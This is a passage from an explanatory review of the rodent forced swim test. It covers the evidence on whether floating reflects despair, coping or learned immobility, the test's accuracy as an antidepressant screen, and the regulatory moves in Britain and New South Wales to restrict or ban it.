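De Pablo's group found that rats floated less in deeper water, too. De Kloet and Molendijk count this as evidence against despair, since deeper water ought to seem more hopeless. But an equally plausible explanation is that rats in deep water have to keep moving because they cannot rest their tails on the bottom.

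Changing the water temperature gives a clearer result. Rats that first swam at 19°C floated more at the retest if the water was 25°C than if it was still 19°C. They seem to have adjusted to the water they were in rather than just repeating what they did the day before.

### After the swim

If swimming makes a rodent despair, we would expect some effect after it leaves the water. Mul and colleagues made mice of two common strains swim every day for five days. The mice floated longer and longer, but according to Molendijk and de Kloet, they showed no sign of disturbed movement, bodily regulation or emotion.

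Valentino, Dufresne and Riccitelli (1990), in *Effects of a single inescapable swim on long-term brain stimulation reward thresholds*, got a more complicated result. In their method, rats work for small electrical pulses to parts of the brain involved in reward. If a rat's threshold, the weakest pulse it will work for, rises, researchers infer that reward has become less effective. The rats had one 15-minute inescapable swim, and the researchers measured their thresholds six times over the next two weeks. Thresholds rose and stayed high for six days in rats first measured three hours after the swim, but did not change in rats first measured after 24 hours.

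A swim can have a lasting effect on reward, and someone who favors the despair reading could fairly cite this. But the timing is a problem for that reading, because rats float a great deal at 24 hours, yet the rats first measured then had normal thresholds. It is unclear why measuring a rat early should make the effect last for days, and the researchers stressed that the two supposed signs of depression did not correspond.

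### Stress hormones and memory

Some of the best evidence that floating at the retest depends on memory comes from experiments on the adrenal glands. These glands release glucocorticoids, hormones that help the body respond to stress and help the brain store memories of stressful events. The main glucocorticoid in rats is corticosterone.

In 1983 Jefferys and colleagues compared intact rats with rats whose adrenal glands they had removed. In the first session the two groups behaved similarly, going from immobile about 30 percent of the time to about 70 percent over the 15 minutes. In a retest a day later, the intact rats were immobile 70 percent of the time and the rats without adrenal glands only 28 percent. Removing the glands left the rats able to learn to float but kept them from carrying this over to the next day.

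De Korte, Veldhuis and de Kloet (1985) then gave rats without adrenal glands a glucocorticoid injection 15 minutes after the first swim. *Glucocorticoids facilitate the retention of acquired immobility during forced swimming* reports that this brought floating at the retest back up. Two synthetic glucocorticoids worked in microgram doses, while corticosterone needed a dose 500 times higher. Two other steroid hormones, aldosterone and progesterone, had no effect. The researchers also gave intact rats a glucocorticoid blocker before the first swim, and at the retest these rats behaved like rats without adrenal glands.

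Timing again suggests that the hormone affects memory rather than mood. Molendijk and de Kloet report that glucocorticoids did not restore floating when rats received them an hour before the retest. If the hormone worked by lowering a rat's mood during the test, an hour before would seem a better time to give it than the previous day. The place where the hormone acts also points to memory. A tiny amount of the blocking drug in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, had the same effect on behavior as a dose about 100,000 times larger given to the whole body. In a part of the hypothalamus that controls the release of stress hormones, the drug changed hormone levels but not floating.

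These experiments don't show what the rat remembers. It might remember that floating keeps its head above water, that someone eventually took it out, or that escape was impossible. A rat could also despair on the first day and, without glucocorticoids, fail to remember why. The hormone evidence therefore fits the first half of Porsolt's proposal, that the rat has learned something, but leaves the second half open.

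Removing a rat's adrenal glands makes it float less but also makes it more likely to become helpless after uncontrollable shock. This is a problem for anyone who treats floating and helplessness as signs of the same depressed state. In *Effects of bilateral adrenalectomy on the induction of learned helplessness behavior*, researchers gave rats 40 minutes of uncontrollable shock and later tested whether they would escape. About 70 percent of the rats without adrenal glands became helpless, compared with 20 to 30 percent of the others, and corticosterone reversed the increase.

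Mouse strains also respond differently to a tank they can't escape. C57BL/6 mice soon float and do so again the next day, unless researchers have damaged their hippocampus. DBA/2 mice mostly keep swimming and rely more on the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits. It would be hard to argue that only the C57BL/6 mice understand that there is no exit.

### The switch to floating

More recent work has traced how the brain shifts an animal from swimming to floating. Stimulating one section of the periaqueductal gray, a region deep in the brainstem, makes animals immobile. The prefrontal cortex normally inhibits this section indirectly, by exciting the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, whose cells inhibit both the periaqueductal gray and the part of the hypothalamus that triggers the release of stress hormones.

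Jason Radley and colleagues showed that stimulating the input from the cortex to this relay makes rats float less and release less stress hormone. During inescapable stress the input weakens, so the relay inhibits the brainstem less and the rat floats more. In Maier and Seligman's account of helplessness, the prefrontal cortex also restrains a reaction that starts lower in the brain. In another experiment, researchers changed how long rats floated by controlling prefrontal cells that project to the dorsal raphe nucleus, the cluster of serotonin cells central to helplessness.

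The pathway through the periaqueductal gray also affects how long animals hang still in tail suspension and how long they hesitate to enter a compartment where they were shocked. It seems to control passive responses to many kinds of threat, so its activity is probably not specific to depression, though it might be more active in a depressed animal.

The circuit work also complicates the idea that floating is learned. Molendijk and de Kloet call passive coping both a default survival mode and an acquired response. Both can be true if an unlearned brainstem reaction produces the floating and the rat's memory of the tank determines how soon it starts on the second day.

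Experiments on dopamine offer more support for a link with depression. Tye and colleagues used light to switch dopamine cells on and off in the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and motivation. Switching the cells off made animals float more without making them less active in general. Within seconds, switching them on reversed the effect of long-term stress on floating. The same cells also influenced behavior in the tail suspension and sucrose preference tests, so in this study the three tests gave consistent results. But Chaudhury and colleagues got opposite results from similar manipulations, and researchers have not fully explained the difference.

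### Do other tests agree?

A single state of depression should show up in more than one test. Molendijk and de Kloet checked this in a sample of swim-test papers published in five journals between 2010 and 2020. For each treatment, such as a drug or a period of stress, they asked whether its effect in the swim test matched its effect in another test on animals from the same study. A match with sucrose preference, for example, meant that the treatment made the animals float more and prefer sugar water less, or the reverse.

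| Test compared with the swim test | Studies | Agreed | Mixed or unclear | Did not agree | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail suspension | 44 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 10.72 (2.04 to 56.60) |
| Sucrose preference | 73 | 36% | 23% | 41% | 0.75 (0.26 to 2.15) |
| Anxiety tests | 139 | 27% | 43% | 30% | 0.89 (0.37 to 2.10) |

An odds ratio of 1 means the result of one test gives no information about the other. Swim-test results were associated with tail-suspension results but not with the animals' preference for sugar or their behavior in anxiety tests.

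The agreement with tail suspension may not mean much. Both tests put an animal in a situation it can't escape for a few minutes and time how long it keeps still, so anything that affects stillness under stress should affect both. Agreement with sucrose preference would have been stronger evidence because that test doesn't require the animal to struggle or keep still. The lack of such agreement is hard to explain if floating reflects a general depressed state.

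However, the estimates are rough. The interval for sucrose preference reaches 2.15, so the data are compatible with a modest link. Many studies fell into the unclear category. In papers that gave the order of the tests, the swim usually came last. Sucrose preference is also an imperfect measure of pleasure, so it could fail to agree with the swim test even if floating did reflect low mood.

### Other readings

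Kathryn Commons and colleagues regard the forced swim test as a measure of how an animal responds to sudden stress. In *The Invalidity of the Forced Swim Test* (2025), the animal-rights group PETA, which campaigns against the test, quotes their view that "the connection between swimming and the human condition begs an abstraction at best." Commons and colleagues accept that passive responses to stress may be typical of depression, but they argue that manipulations meant to model other conditions, including autism, also affect the test's results, so a change in floating is not specific to depression.

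In 2018, Anyan and Amir asked whether rodents were "too depressed to swim or too afraid to stop." They reversed the usual interpretation, reading continued swimming as a sign of anxiety and floating as a sign that the animal is calmer. Hawkins's observation that floating rats defecated less at the retest fits this reading well. But Molendijk and de Kloet's comparison found that floating was unrelated to behavior in anxiety tests, and Petit-Demouliere and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same result. If swimming were a sign of fear, anxiolytics should also make rats float more. Porsolt's group found that these drugs had no effect, and de Kloet and Molendijk list benzodiazepines among the drugs that have reduced floating.

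Unal and Canbeyli proposed that floating resembles the slowed movement of some severely depressed patients, which psychiatrists call psychomotor retardation. This is a more modest claim than despair because it concerns movement, which researchers can observe in both species. Animals that spent more time awake but inactive in their home cages later floated more, which supports the claim. But slowed movement should also be visible outside the water, and Porsolt's antidepressants made rats more active in the tank at doses that made them less active in the open. Molendijk and de Kloet, in *Coping with the forced swim stressor* (2019), reject both this reading and the anxiety reading as anthropomorphic, that is, as projecting human conditions onto the animal. Their objection seems too hasty for slowed movement, which does not require the rat to feel anything.

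Gencturk and Unal still see some connection between floating and depression, because stress before the swim tends to increase floating and several kinds of antidepressant treatment reduce it. They also object to the claim that antidepressants work in the test by disrupting memory. Enriched housing improves learning, so if floating is learned, it should make rats float more, yet it often makes them float less. This is a good objection to the memory explanation but a weaker one to the broader coping view, since animals from enriched cages might be more willing to try things.

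De Kloet and Molendijk report that rats that exercise float more, whereas enriched housing has the opposite effect. Yet exercise helps many people with depression, and rats that exercise cope better with stress. If floating measured low mood, this result would mean that exercise lowers rats' mood. Early-life adversity, a risk factor for depression in people, does not reliably change floating.

Gencturk and Unal also answer the complaint that antidepressants work too fast in the tank, compared with how long they take to improve mood in people. In people, the drugs change responses to emotional and social cues before mood improves, and reduced floating might be a similar early sign. Researchers could test this by comparing floating with rodent tests of emotional bias, but the one such comparison that Gencturk and Unal cite found no correlation.

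In *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test*, Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,907 papers on the test in rats and described researchers as still divided over whether floating reflects despair or adaptive coping and learning.

### Is coping an inference too?

"Coping" can attribute an inner state to the rat, just as "despair" does, though it sounds more cautious. De Kloet and Molendijk write that a rodent becomes passive when it appraises its situation as inescapable, but an appraisal happens inside the animal and nobody observes it directly. They also note that the dictionary defines coping as dealing effectively with something difficult. The word therefore implies that the animal is managing reasonably well, which is a judgment about its welfare as much as its behavior.

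Researchers use "coping" in two ways, which causes part of the confusion. They may mean only that floating saves energy and helps a rat survive, which Nishimura's experiment supports. This claim implies nothing about what the rat feels, and it is even compatible with despair, since a low mood might be what makes an animal stop wasting energy. Researchers may instead mean that the rat has assessed the threat and changed its strategy, which needs evidence beyond the fact that floating is useful.

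Some of the evidence that floating reflects a lasting coping style comes from its link to other traits. Mice that are slow to attack a rival also tend to float more and to release more corticosterone under stress. Molendijk and de Kloet describe such animals as flexible and report that they do well when they move to new surroundings. This suggests that floating can be part of a healthy way of dealing with threats. But many of these comparisons use strains that researchers bred for one trait, and selective breeding can change unrelated traits by accident.

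In the 1980s de Kloet and colleagues preferred the terms "acquired immobility" or "retention of a behaviour." These are probably the safest terms because they describe only what happens in the tank, leaving further experiments to establish whether the rat is coping, despairing or doing something else.

### What would separate the readings?

If floating is a way of coping by saving energy, hungry rats should float at least as much as well-fed ones. But when researchers withheld food for 24 hours, rats were less likely to retain floating at the retest, and glucose restored retention. The simplest explanation is that the brain needs fuel to store the memory, which would make the result irrelevant to why rats float. Researchers could check this by withholding food only after the memory has had time to form. If hungry rats still floated less, that would be some evidence against the energy-saving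 account.

The main question for the despair reading is whether the state also affects behavior outside the tank. O'Neill and Valentino's findings from bar-pressing rats and Mul's findings from mice suggest that it does not, although Valentino's reward-threshold findings leave some doubt. A stronger test would measure floating and several unrelated behaviors that don't depend on stillness in the same animals, then check whether those that float most also lose interest in rewards.

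The most direct test would be to offer a floating rat a rope or platform. A rat that has given up hope of escape should ignore it or respond slowly, while one that is saving its strength until something changes should climb out promptly. O'Neill and Valentino did not test this, because they gave their rats an exit on the first day, not while the rats were floating at the retest. If a rat climbed out at once, that would be strong evidence against despair. A rat that stayed put would be harder to interpret, because it might be cold or tired, or might not have noticed the rope. Researchers would therefore also need to offer the rope to rats that had spent just as long in the water but were still swimming.

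## Does the swim test find drugs that work in people?

The swim test could be useful whatever floating means, if the compounds that keep rats swimming also help patients. De Kloet and Molendijk note that Hawkins's group endorsed the test as a way to look for antidepressants while rejecting the idea that floating reflects despair.

The Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), written for the British government, describes how the test could pick out an antidepressant even if no rat in the experiment was depressed. An antidepressant might switch off whatever causes depression, or it might start a separate process that compensates for the illness. A drug that compensates could act in much the same way in a healthy rat.

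### Validation on known treatments

Porsolt's group validated the test with treatments that psychiatrists already used. The two main kinds of drug were tricyclics and monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which slow the breakdown of monoamines. In the 1950s, doctors had found that the first of these inhibitors, the tuberculosis drug iproniazid, improved patients' sense of well-being. *Behavioural despair in rats* also reported positive results with iprindole and mianserin, two unusual antidepressants that the standard laboratory tests of the time did not detect. The group therefore hoped to use the swim test to discover new kinds of antidepressant.

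Nearly all the drugs used to validate the swim test acted on monoamines, and the test may mainly detect that action. In one experiment that Petit-Demouliere and colleagues cite, the SSRI paroxetine reduced floating in normal mice but not in mice that lacked one type of serotonin receptor. A drug that relieves depression without acting on monoamines might leave floating unchanged, and a company that relied on the test would then drop it. Rats' response to electroconvulsive shock is some evidence that the test can detect other treatments, but shock affects the brain in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused the response.

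Supporters often say that every antidepressant in use passes the test. Understanding Animal Research, a British group that defends animal experiments, makes this claim in its *Factsheet on the forced swim test* and calls the test highly effective as a screen. The Animals in Science Committee says more carefully that at least one published report has found reduced floating for each licensed class of antidepressant. This record is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because if companies drop the compounds that fail, few of those compounds will become licensed drugs, and the licensed ones will tend to pass however many good drugs the test misses. Researchers also changed the procedure after it failed to detect SSRIs reliably.

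### Drugs that pass but don't treat depression

In 1988 Borsini and Meli reviewed drug studies in mice and counted a drug as positive if it reduced floating by at least 20 percent. By that standard 94 percent of antidepressants were positive, but so were 83 percent of all drug classes. The second figure counts classes rather than individual drugs, so it isn't a proper false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 83 percent, a positive result would multiply the odds that a drug is an antidepressant by only 94 ÷ 83, or 1.13.

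Petit-Demouliere and colleagues attribute much of this to method, since some laboratories had changed the scoring or used automatic recorders. They also argue that a separate measure of general activity would have identified the stimulants, such as amphetamine and caffeine. Anticholinergics (drugs that block the messenger acetylcholine) and antihistamines also reduce floating, and NC3Rs also lists some antipsychotics and anxiolytics.

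Laboratories can avoid some of these false positives by changing the apparatus. Sunal and colleagues tested mice in tanks of different widths and found that caffeine, anticholinergics and antihistamines looked like antidepressants in the usual 10 cm cylinder but could be distinguished from them in wider tanks. Another group placed mice on a wheel in the water and counted its turns. Every antidepressant they tried increased the count, while tranquilizers, anticholinergics and antihistamines did not.

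Whether stimulants count as false positives in the swim test depends on which benefit in people the test is supposed to predict. Amphetamine is not a standard treatment for depression, but NC3Rs points out that doctors sometimes give stimulants to elderly or terminally ill patients and find that their mood improves.

### Drugs that work but fail

The best-known drugs that the test missed were the SSRIs, which became the most widely used antidepressants. In the original rat test, different studies found that fluoxetine had no effect, worked only at very high doses, or could increase or decrease floating. Paroxetine had no effect, and sertraline usually worked only at very high doses or after two weeks of treatment. In reviews published between 1990 and 1992, Porsolt himself concluded that the test failed to detect SSRIs. It is therefore odd that *For decades, scientists have used the mouse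 forced swim test*, from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, says the test played a part in developing Prozac (fluoxetine) and Zoloft (sertraline).

Detke, Rickels and Lucki (1995), in *Active behaviors in the rat forced swimming test*, suspected that the problem was timing only the floating. They gave each rat three injections over the day between its two swims, then filmed the second swim. Every five seconds, a rater who did not know which treatment the rat had received recorded whether it was floating, swimming around, climbing (moving its forepaws in and out of the water, usually against the wall) or diving. Each five-minute session gave 60 observations.

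All three SSRIs reduced floating and increased swimming. Desipramine and maprotiline, which act mainly on noradrenaline, also reduced floating but increased climbing. The table gives average counts for some of the other drugs and for the untreated rats in each drug's experiment.

| Treatment | Floating | Swimming | Climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 26.4 | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| Diazepam (anxiolytic) | 24.0 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
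| Amphetamine (stimulant) | 2.2 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| Saline, second experiment | 35.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gepirone (activates a serotonin receptor) | 28.2 | 25.4 | 6.2 |

Diazepam had no reliable effect, as it should in a test for antidepressants. But amphetamine produced the same pattern as desipramine and maprotiline, only stronger. The new scoring can suggest whether an antidepressant works through serotonin or noradrenaline, but it doesn't separate noradrenaline drugs from stimulants. Researchers still need to measure activity outside the swim test to tell those apart. None of the antidepressants made rats more active in a dry cage, and fluoxetine cut their crossings of the cage from about 66 to 20.

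It is less clear that the test detected SSRIs because of separate scoring. In this experiment the SSRIs reduced floating as well as increasing swimming, so timing floating alone could in principle have detected them. The deeper water may have made the difference, since the rats could stand in Porsolt's tank but not in this one. The counting method may also have helped. When the same rater rescored a sample of the sessions with a stopwatch, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on climbing (a correlation of 0.99) but only moderately on floating (0.68).

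### One dose in rats, weeks in people

The mismatch in timing between rats and patients is also a practical problem when screening drugs, because a company can't tell from a positive result how quickly a new drug would help.

One reply is that repeated doses work better than single ones. Dulawa and colleagues put fluoxetine in the drinking water of BALB/c mice and found that it reduced floating after 24 days but not after four. Petit-Demouliere and colleagues count this in the test's favor because antidepressants also take time to work in patients. But they also cite a study in which a single injection of fluoxetine worked in another strain, and PETA notes that Dulawa's long treatment had no effect in three other strains. The delay in BALB/c mice might have more to do with the dose, the way the mice received it or the strain than with how antidepressants work.

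Another defense relies on the early changes that antidepressants cause in how people respond to emotional cues. NC3Rs points out that these changes also appear in healthy volunteers after a single dose. If reduced floating is the rat's version of that early change, a single dose might have a relevant effect in a healthy rat too.

Ketamine's timing in patients is closer to that of the test. But slower drugs also reduce floating after one dose, so a company can't tell from a positive result whether its new drug will act quickly, like ketamine, or slowly, like imipramine.

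The test also doesn't reliably detect fast-acting drugs. PETA describes the results for newer ones as varied and says most of the evidence supporting their use came from people. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* finds the same inconsistency for psychedelics. It suggests the studies may have differed in the strain of rodent, the delay before testing or the animals' earlier experience of the test. Even if these differences explain the results, a company testing an unknown compound would have no way of knowing which strain or delay to choose.

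### How solid are the drug effects?

*Revisiting the validity of the mouse forced swim test* (Kara, Stukalin and Einat) combined studies that gave standard antidepressants to male mice shortly before a standard swim. It expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups divided by the spread of scores within them. All the drugs reduced floating, which is good evidence that the basic finding is real. But the analysis covered only drugs already known to treat depression, so it can't show how often ineffective drugs also reduce floating or whether the test would detect a new kind of antidepressant.

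The size of the effect also depends heavily on the strain of mouse. Desipramine had no effect on floating in C3H/HeJ mice but reduced it by almost 60 percent in BALB/cJ mice. In one common line of C57BL/6 mice, Petit-Demouliere and colleagues found that only one antidepressant, bupropion, worked. Some strains hardly float at all, which leaves little for a drug to reduce. This may explain part of the variation, but it can't be the main reason, because a comparison of strains found no link between how long untreated mice floated and how strongly they responded to antidepressants. With this much variation, one published success for each class of antidepressant is an easy standard to meet.

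Published effects are probably larger than the true ones. PETA cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Martins and colleagues that found inflated effect sizes and "remarkable" publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Only 1 percent of the studies reported a sample-size calculation, randomization or blinding. PETA wants the test abolished, but its account fits with how laboratories often use known antidepressants. If a standard drug doesn't work, researchers may blame the experiment and leave it unpublished.

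*Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews* (2025) describes a review of animal studies of depression in which 19 percent of the studies with images raised concerns about gross error or manipulation, enough to distort the review's findings. That figure is not specific to the swim test, but pooled estimates of drug effects in the test could have the same problem.

### What is a positive result worth?

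Even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false positives if few of the compounds work. Suppose a company screens 1,000 compounds, of which 50 are effective antidepressants (these figures are invented). The test detects 80 percent of the effective ones, or 40. It also passes 20 percent of the ineffective ones in the first row of the table and 80 percent in the second.

| False-alarm rate | Effective compounds that pass | Ineffective compounds that pass | Share of passing compounds that work |
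|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 40 ÷ 230 = 17% |
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

The first screen would be useful even with a success rate of only 17 percent. The company would have to try fewer than six compounds in people for each one that worked, instead of 20 without the screen. But it would also throw away ten effective drugs. The second screen is worthless because its success rate is 5 percent, the same as with no screening.

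We can't judge the real swim test from the failures alone. We also need to know how often compounds succeed in people after passing it, and how often they succeed without it.

### The companies' record

Trunnell and Carvalho (2021), in *The forced swim test has poor accuracy for identifying novel antidepressants*, found 109 compounds that major drug companies had put through the test and checked what happened to them. Companies or other researchers had explored only 31 of these (28 percent) for antidepressant effects in people. The test seemed to have correctly predicted that three of the compounds would work, but none of the 109 had been approved for any type of depression.

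Constança Carvalho is at the University of Lisbon, and Emily Trunnell works for PETA. Trunnell's affiliation is a good reason to look closely at how they counted, but it doesn't make the count wrong.

A summary by Prater on PETA's website, *PETA Scientist's Published Paper Pokes Holes in Flimsy Pharma Defense*, says that the test matched the outcome in people for seven of the 31 compounds. Those seven are most likely the three successes and four compounds that failed in both rodents and people. If the other 24 were all false positives, 3 of the 27 compounds that tested positive worked in people, or 11 percent. The share would be higher if some of the 24 were effective drugs that the test missed. *Encore*, a review of animal models, says instead that seven of the 31 had antidepressant effects in people. If so, the test missed four of the seven effective drugs, which would be much more damaging.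 Prater's version seems more likely to reflect what the paper found, since PETA employs the paper's first author.

An 11 percent success rate would not be far below the 17 percent in the invented example, where the screen was useful. Judging that rate requires knowing how often comparable compounds succeed without the test, and the 31 cases don't include that comparison. The other 78 compounds provide little evidence for or against the test. The Animals in Science Committee replies to Trunnell and Carvalho that companies abandon candidates for many reasons, and a compound that nobody tried in depressed people has no result to count.

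The test probably also helped decide which compounds went forward to clinical trials. Companies have little reason to give patients a compound that failed in rats, so it is hard to learn how many good drugs the test misses. This selection has less effect on the share of compounds passing the test that work in people, so the low number of successes is still evidence against the test. But the clinical trials may have missed some drugs that work, because many patients in antidepressant trials improve on placebo, which can hide a drug's benefit.

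The best check would be to try compounds in people regardless of their swim test results, but that would be expensive and hard to justify. The nearest substitute is to look at drugs that reached patients without depending on the test. SSRIs came into use while the standard rat version was failing to detect them reliably, and ketamine's antidepressant effects were identified more through studies in people than through the swim test. The test's results for these drugs are mixed, but they are probably a better guide to how it would perform on new compounds than its near-perfect record with older drugs.

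### Is it still useful as a screen?

Many researchers who reject the despair reading still see a limited role for the test. Molendijk and de Kloet grant it "some validity" for predicting antidepressant potential, though they say 1980s research showed that it could find drugs similar to tricyclics, with many false positives and false negatives. Petit-Demouliere and colleagues considered it perhaps the best available first screen. Brandwein and colleagues suggest that it could be part of a larger set of tests. The test is cheap and fast, and a company looking for another drug that acts on serotonin or noradrenaline could reasonably learn something from it.

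The Animals in Science Committee accepts that screening drugs may justify using the test, but advises against using it as a model of depression. The committee says researchers have to check the screen again whenever a new type of treatment appears, because nobody knows why the screen works. It could not say whether the test would detect classes of antidepressant not yet developed, which are the ones companies most need to find because existing drugs don't work for many patients.

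Drug regulators do not require the swim test. NC3Rs' *Forced swim test in rodents* describes a paper that NC3Rs staff wrote with staff of the British medicines regulator, partly because some researchers had wrongly justified the test by saying the law required it. PETA says that the paper also warned that the test could screen out effective antidepressants, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has confirmed it does not need the data either. Regulators do expect convincing evidence that a compound is likely to work before a company gives it to patients, and swim-test results can be part of that evidence.

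The European Medicines Agency went further when it assessed esketamine, a form of ketamine taken as a nasal spray. The company had run no studies of its own in animal models of depression. In its *Assessment report* (2019), the agency agreed with the company that such models, and behavioral tests sensitive to antidepressants, are "poorly predictive for the human situation." Many published rodent studies had found antidepressant-like effects of ketamine, but at higher concentrations than the spray produces. The agency decided that more animal studies would add nothing useful, because it already knew how the drug acted on its receptor and had enough evidence of its effects in people. Companies with a new compound lack that evidence, which is why some still use the swim test.

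## Why did the despair reading last so long?

Most of the experiments that count against the despair reading date from the late 1970s and the 1980s. Molendijk and de Kloet recall that Hawkins's view of floating as an adaptive response was the leading view then. Around 2000 the test became popular again, now as a quick measure of depression, and they write that the earlier findings were "largely brushed away."

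### From drug screen to measure of depression

Han (2026), in *Validity arguments on the legitimacy and ethics of the forced swim test*, points out that Porsolt worked for drug companies and wanted a fast way to find antidepressants. But from the start, Porsolt's group also called the behavior "despair" and linked it to learned helplessness, which made a drug screen sound like a model of an illness. Han suggests that the word may have come from Harry Harlow's studies of infant monkeys, which protested when separated and then seemed to despair, although Porsolt's group did not cite those studies.

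In the early 2000s, geneticists were making mice with mutations linked to depression in people, and other laboratories were producing many kinds of stressed mice. They all needed a way to tell whether the animals had changed. A swim test takes six minutes per mouse and needs little equipment or training. Porsolt had conceded to Hawkins that the procedure was not a model of depression, but he now recommended it for research on genetically altered mice because it was simple and reproducible. Cryan and Mombereau listed 40 modified strains with depression-like features, and researchers had used the swim test on 35 of them.

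This new use reversed the original inference. In drug screening, a compound that reduces floating might be an antidepressant, and researchers can check the method on drugs that already work in patients. Geneticists instead infer that a mutation that increases floating might cause depression, but they have no mice known to be depressed with which to check the method. The screen's success with older drugs therefore gave little support to the new use.

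The depression label could also reinforce itself. Once researchers counted floating as depression-like, they labeled each strain that floated more as depressed, and the growing number of such strains made the test look well established. Han argues that this also shaped ideas about the genetics of depression, by favoring the biological pathways that existing antidepressants act on.

Some pharmacologists objected early. NC3Rs cites a 2001 article by Gardier and Bourin on the proper use of gene-deleted mice as models of depression, and a reply the same year from Lucki, who had helped design the method of scoring swimming and climbing separately.

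### What papers call floating

The number of papers using the test grew from 1979 until about 2014, then leveled off at about 600 a year. Molendijk and de Kloet drew a random sample from those published between mid-2018 and mid-2020 and recorded how immobility was interpreted in 212 of them. The table compares the results with those from their earlier sample. The published figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

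| Interpretation of immobility | 2014–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression-like behavior | 72% | 58% |
| Response to a possible antidepressant | 19% | 30% |
| Coping | 2% | 5% |
| Something else | 8% | 9% |

The depression label became less common, but few papers replaced it with the coping label. Most of the change came from papers that treated floating as a response to a possible antidepressant. Molendijk and de Kloet attribute this to a fashion for testing foods and herbs, which accounted for about a tenth of all swim-test papers.

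Laboratories that stressed their animals first were more likely to call floating depression-like, and the share of papers using prior stress had risen from 24 to 40 percent. The label was also more common in papers from China, which produced about a third of the sample. But these links were weak. Knowing an experiment's region would reduce errors in guessing its label by only about 5 percent. The label was equally common in highly cited journals, so carelessness at minor journals does not explain its use.

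Researchers who read the criticism sometimes changed their minds. Molendijk and de Kloet sent a questionnaire to researchers behind 84 papers that had cited their critiques, and 52 percent replied that they had switched from a label such as "depression-like" to passive coping. These researchers knew the argument well enough to cite it, so the figure probably overstates how much the argument persuaded the field.

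Use of the test may be falling. With the same search terms, Han found 653 papers for 2020, 622 for 2021 and 574 for 2022, and suggests that concern about the test may be growing. But two years is a short period, and laboratory closures during the pandemic could have contributed to the drop. A 2026 review by Brandwein and colleagues found the field still divided between the despair and coping readings. They have also compiled a database of the drugs and set-ups that researchers tried in rats up to the end of 2021, partly so that laboratories can avoid repeating experiments.

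### Why journals left the label alone

Molendijk and de Kloet also asked the chief editors of five journals that publish many swim-test papers what they thought of calling floating depression-like. All five replied. Four gave an opinion of the test as a measure of depression, all of them critical.

The editors of *Biological Psychiatry*, where Eric Nestler was a section editor, regretted that so many studies still described floating as depression or despair ("That's not good for the field"), but they did not want to censor authors. The editors of *Physiology & Behavior* thought researchers often over-interpreted the test and left the matter to reviewers. The editors of *Neuroscience* did not want to reject papers over the label until authors and reviewers had accepted the criticism themselves. *Behavioral Brain Research* had no position. Only *Psychoneuroendocrinology* had a policy of reminding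 authors about other explanations for immobility, but its editors also preferred not to prescribe an interpretation.

Reviewers of swim-test papers often use the test themselves, and many have called floating depression-like in their own work. Editors can reasonably leave scientific judgments to reviewers, but if they wait for reviewers to object and reviewers accept what journals usually print, the label can stay in use even when the editors doubt it.

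### Funders and governments

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) could influence researchers before they ran an experiment, because it decides which projects to fund. In an earlier notice, NIMH described the swim, tail suspension and sucrose preference tests as "rarely predictive of human outcomes." In *A Hypothesis-Based Approach*, a message that accompanied the 2019 notice, NIMH's director went further and denied that any true animal model of a psychiatric disorder exists.

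The message criticized a common kind of proposal, in which a researcher creates a mouse and then "validates" it with a series of tests for similarities to patients. If a laboratory runs enough tests, some will show a similarity by chance, and those results are the most likely to be published. NIMH asked applicants to start with a specific question about biology and choose the animal and the measurement to suit it. It discouraged the swim test but did not forbid it.

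In 2022 the Home Office, which licenses animal experiments in Britain, asked the Animals in Science Committee for advice on the forced swim test. The committee reviewed 18 licences that allowed the test. Many listed it as one of several options without making clear whether anyone would use it. None of those that mentioned depression explained how floating related to the symptoms doctors use to diagnose it, or why floating should indicate depression rather than another disorder. In 2023 the committee advised against using the test as a model of depression, including in genetically altered mice, and told the regulator to reject it for any study of anxiety. It did not rule out using the test for research on stress or for drug screening.

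The minister responsible, Lord Sharpe, accepted the advice in March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Advice on the use of the forced swim test*. Both sides welcomed parts of his reply. NC3Rs' *Statement in response to a letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom* emphasizes further restriction and closer scrutiny of proposals. In *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom responding to the ASC forced swim test report*, written for Understanding Animal Research, Meredith (2024) said the government had accepted the test as an effective screen with no non-animal replacement. That September, NC3Rs called the test's use as a model of depression "indefensible," but was less critical of its use for screening.

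In November 2025, the UK government set a firmer rule in *Replacing animals in science* (2025), a strategy for moving research away from animals. According to the Alliance for Human Relevant Science (2025), which supports that aim, the government will grant no new licences for the test and end existing ones by 2028. The rule applies to the test as a model of depression, so it may still allow other uses.

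In October 2022, a New South Wales parliamentary committee recommended that the state rapidly phase out the forced swim test, and in March 2024 the state became the first jurisdiction in the world to ban it. The state's *Animal Research Amendment Act* (2024) defines the test as research in which an animal other than a fish has to swim because it cannot escape or stand. The maximum penalty includes a year in prison. Researchers who already had permission to use the test could renew that permission once. Australia's main medical research funder already opposed the test, but The New Daily's *World-first ban on animal smoking, forced swim tests* (2024) reported that a few groups were still using it.

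The Australian definition does not mention depression, so it applies equally to laboratories that screen drugs, study stress hormones or claim to measure despair. The British committee judged each purpose separately.

### Scientific and welfare reasons

The two approaches correspond to different objections to the test. The scientific objection is that floating does not measure depression, which is a reason to stop using the test for that purpose but not for others. The welfare objection is that putting an animal in water it cannot leave is cruel, whatever the researcher hopes to learn.

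The objections combine when regulators weigh an experiment's harm against its expected benefit. If a test reveals little about depression, the animal's distress is harder to justify. Han shows how PETA built its campaign on this reasoning. Emily Trunnell told Han that she first heard about the test in graduate school, when two neuroscientists complained that people still used it. She chose it as "low-hanging fruit" when she was at PETA.

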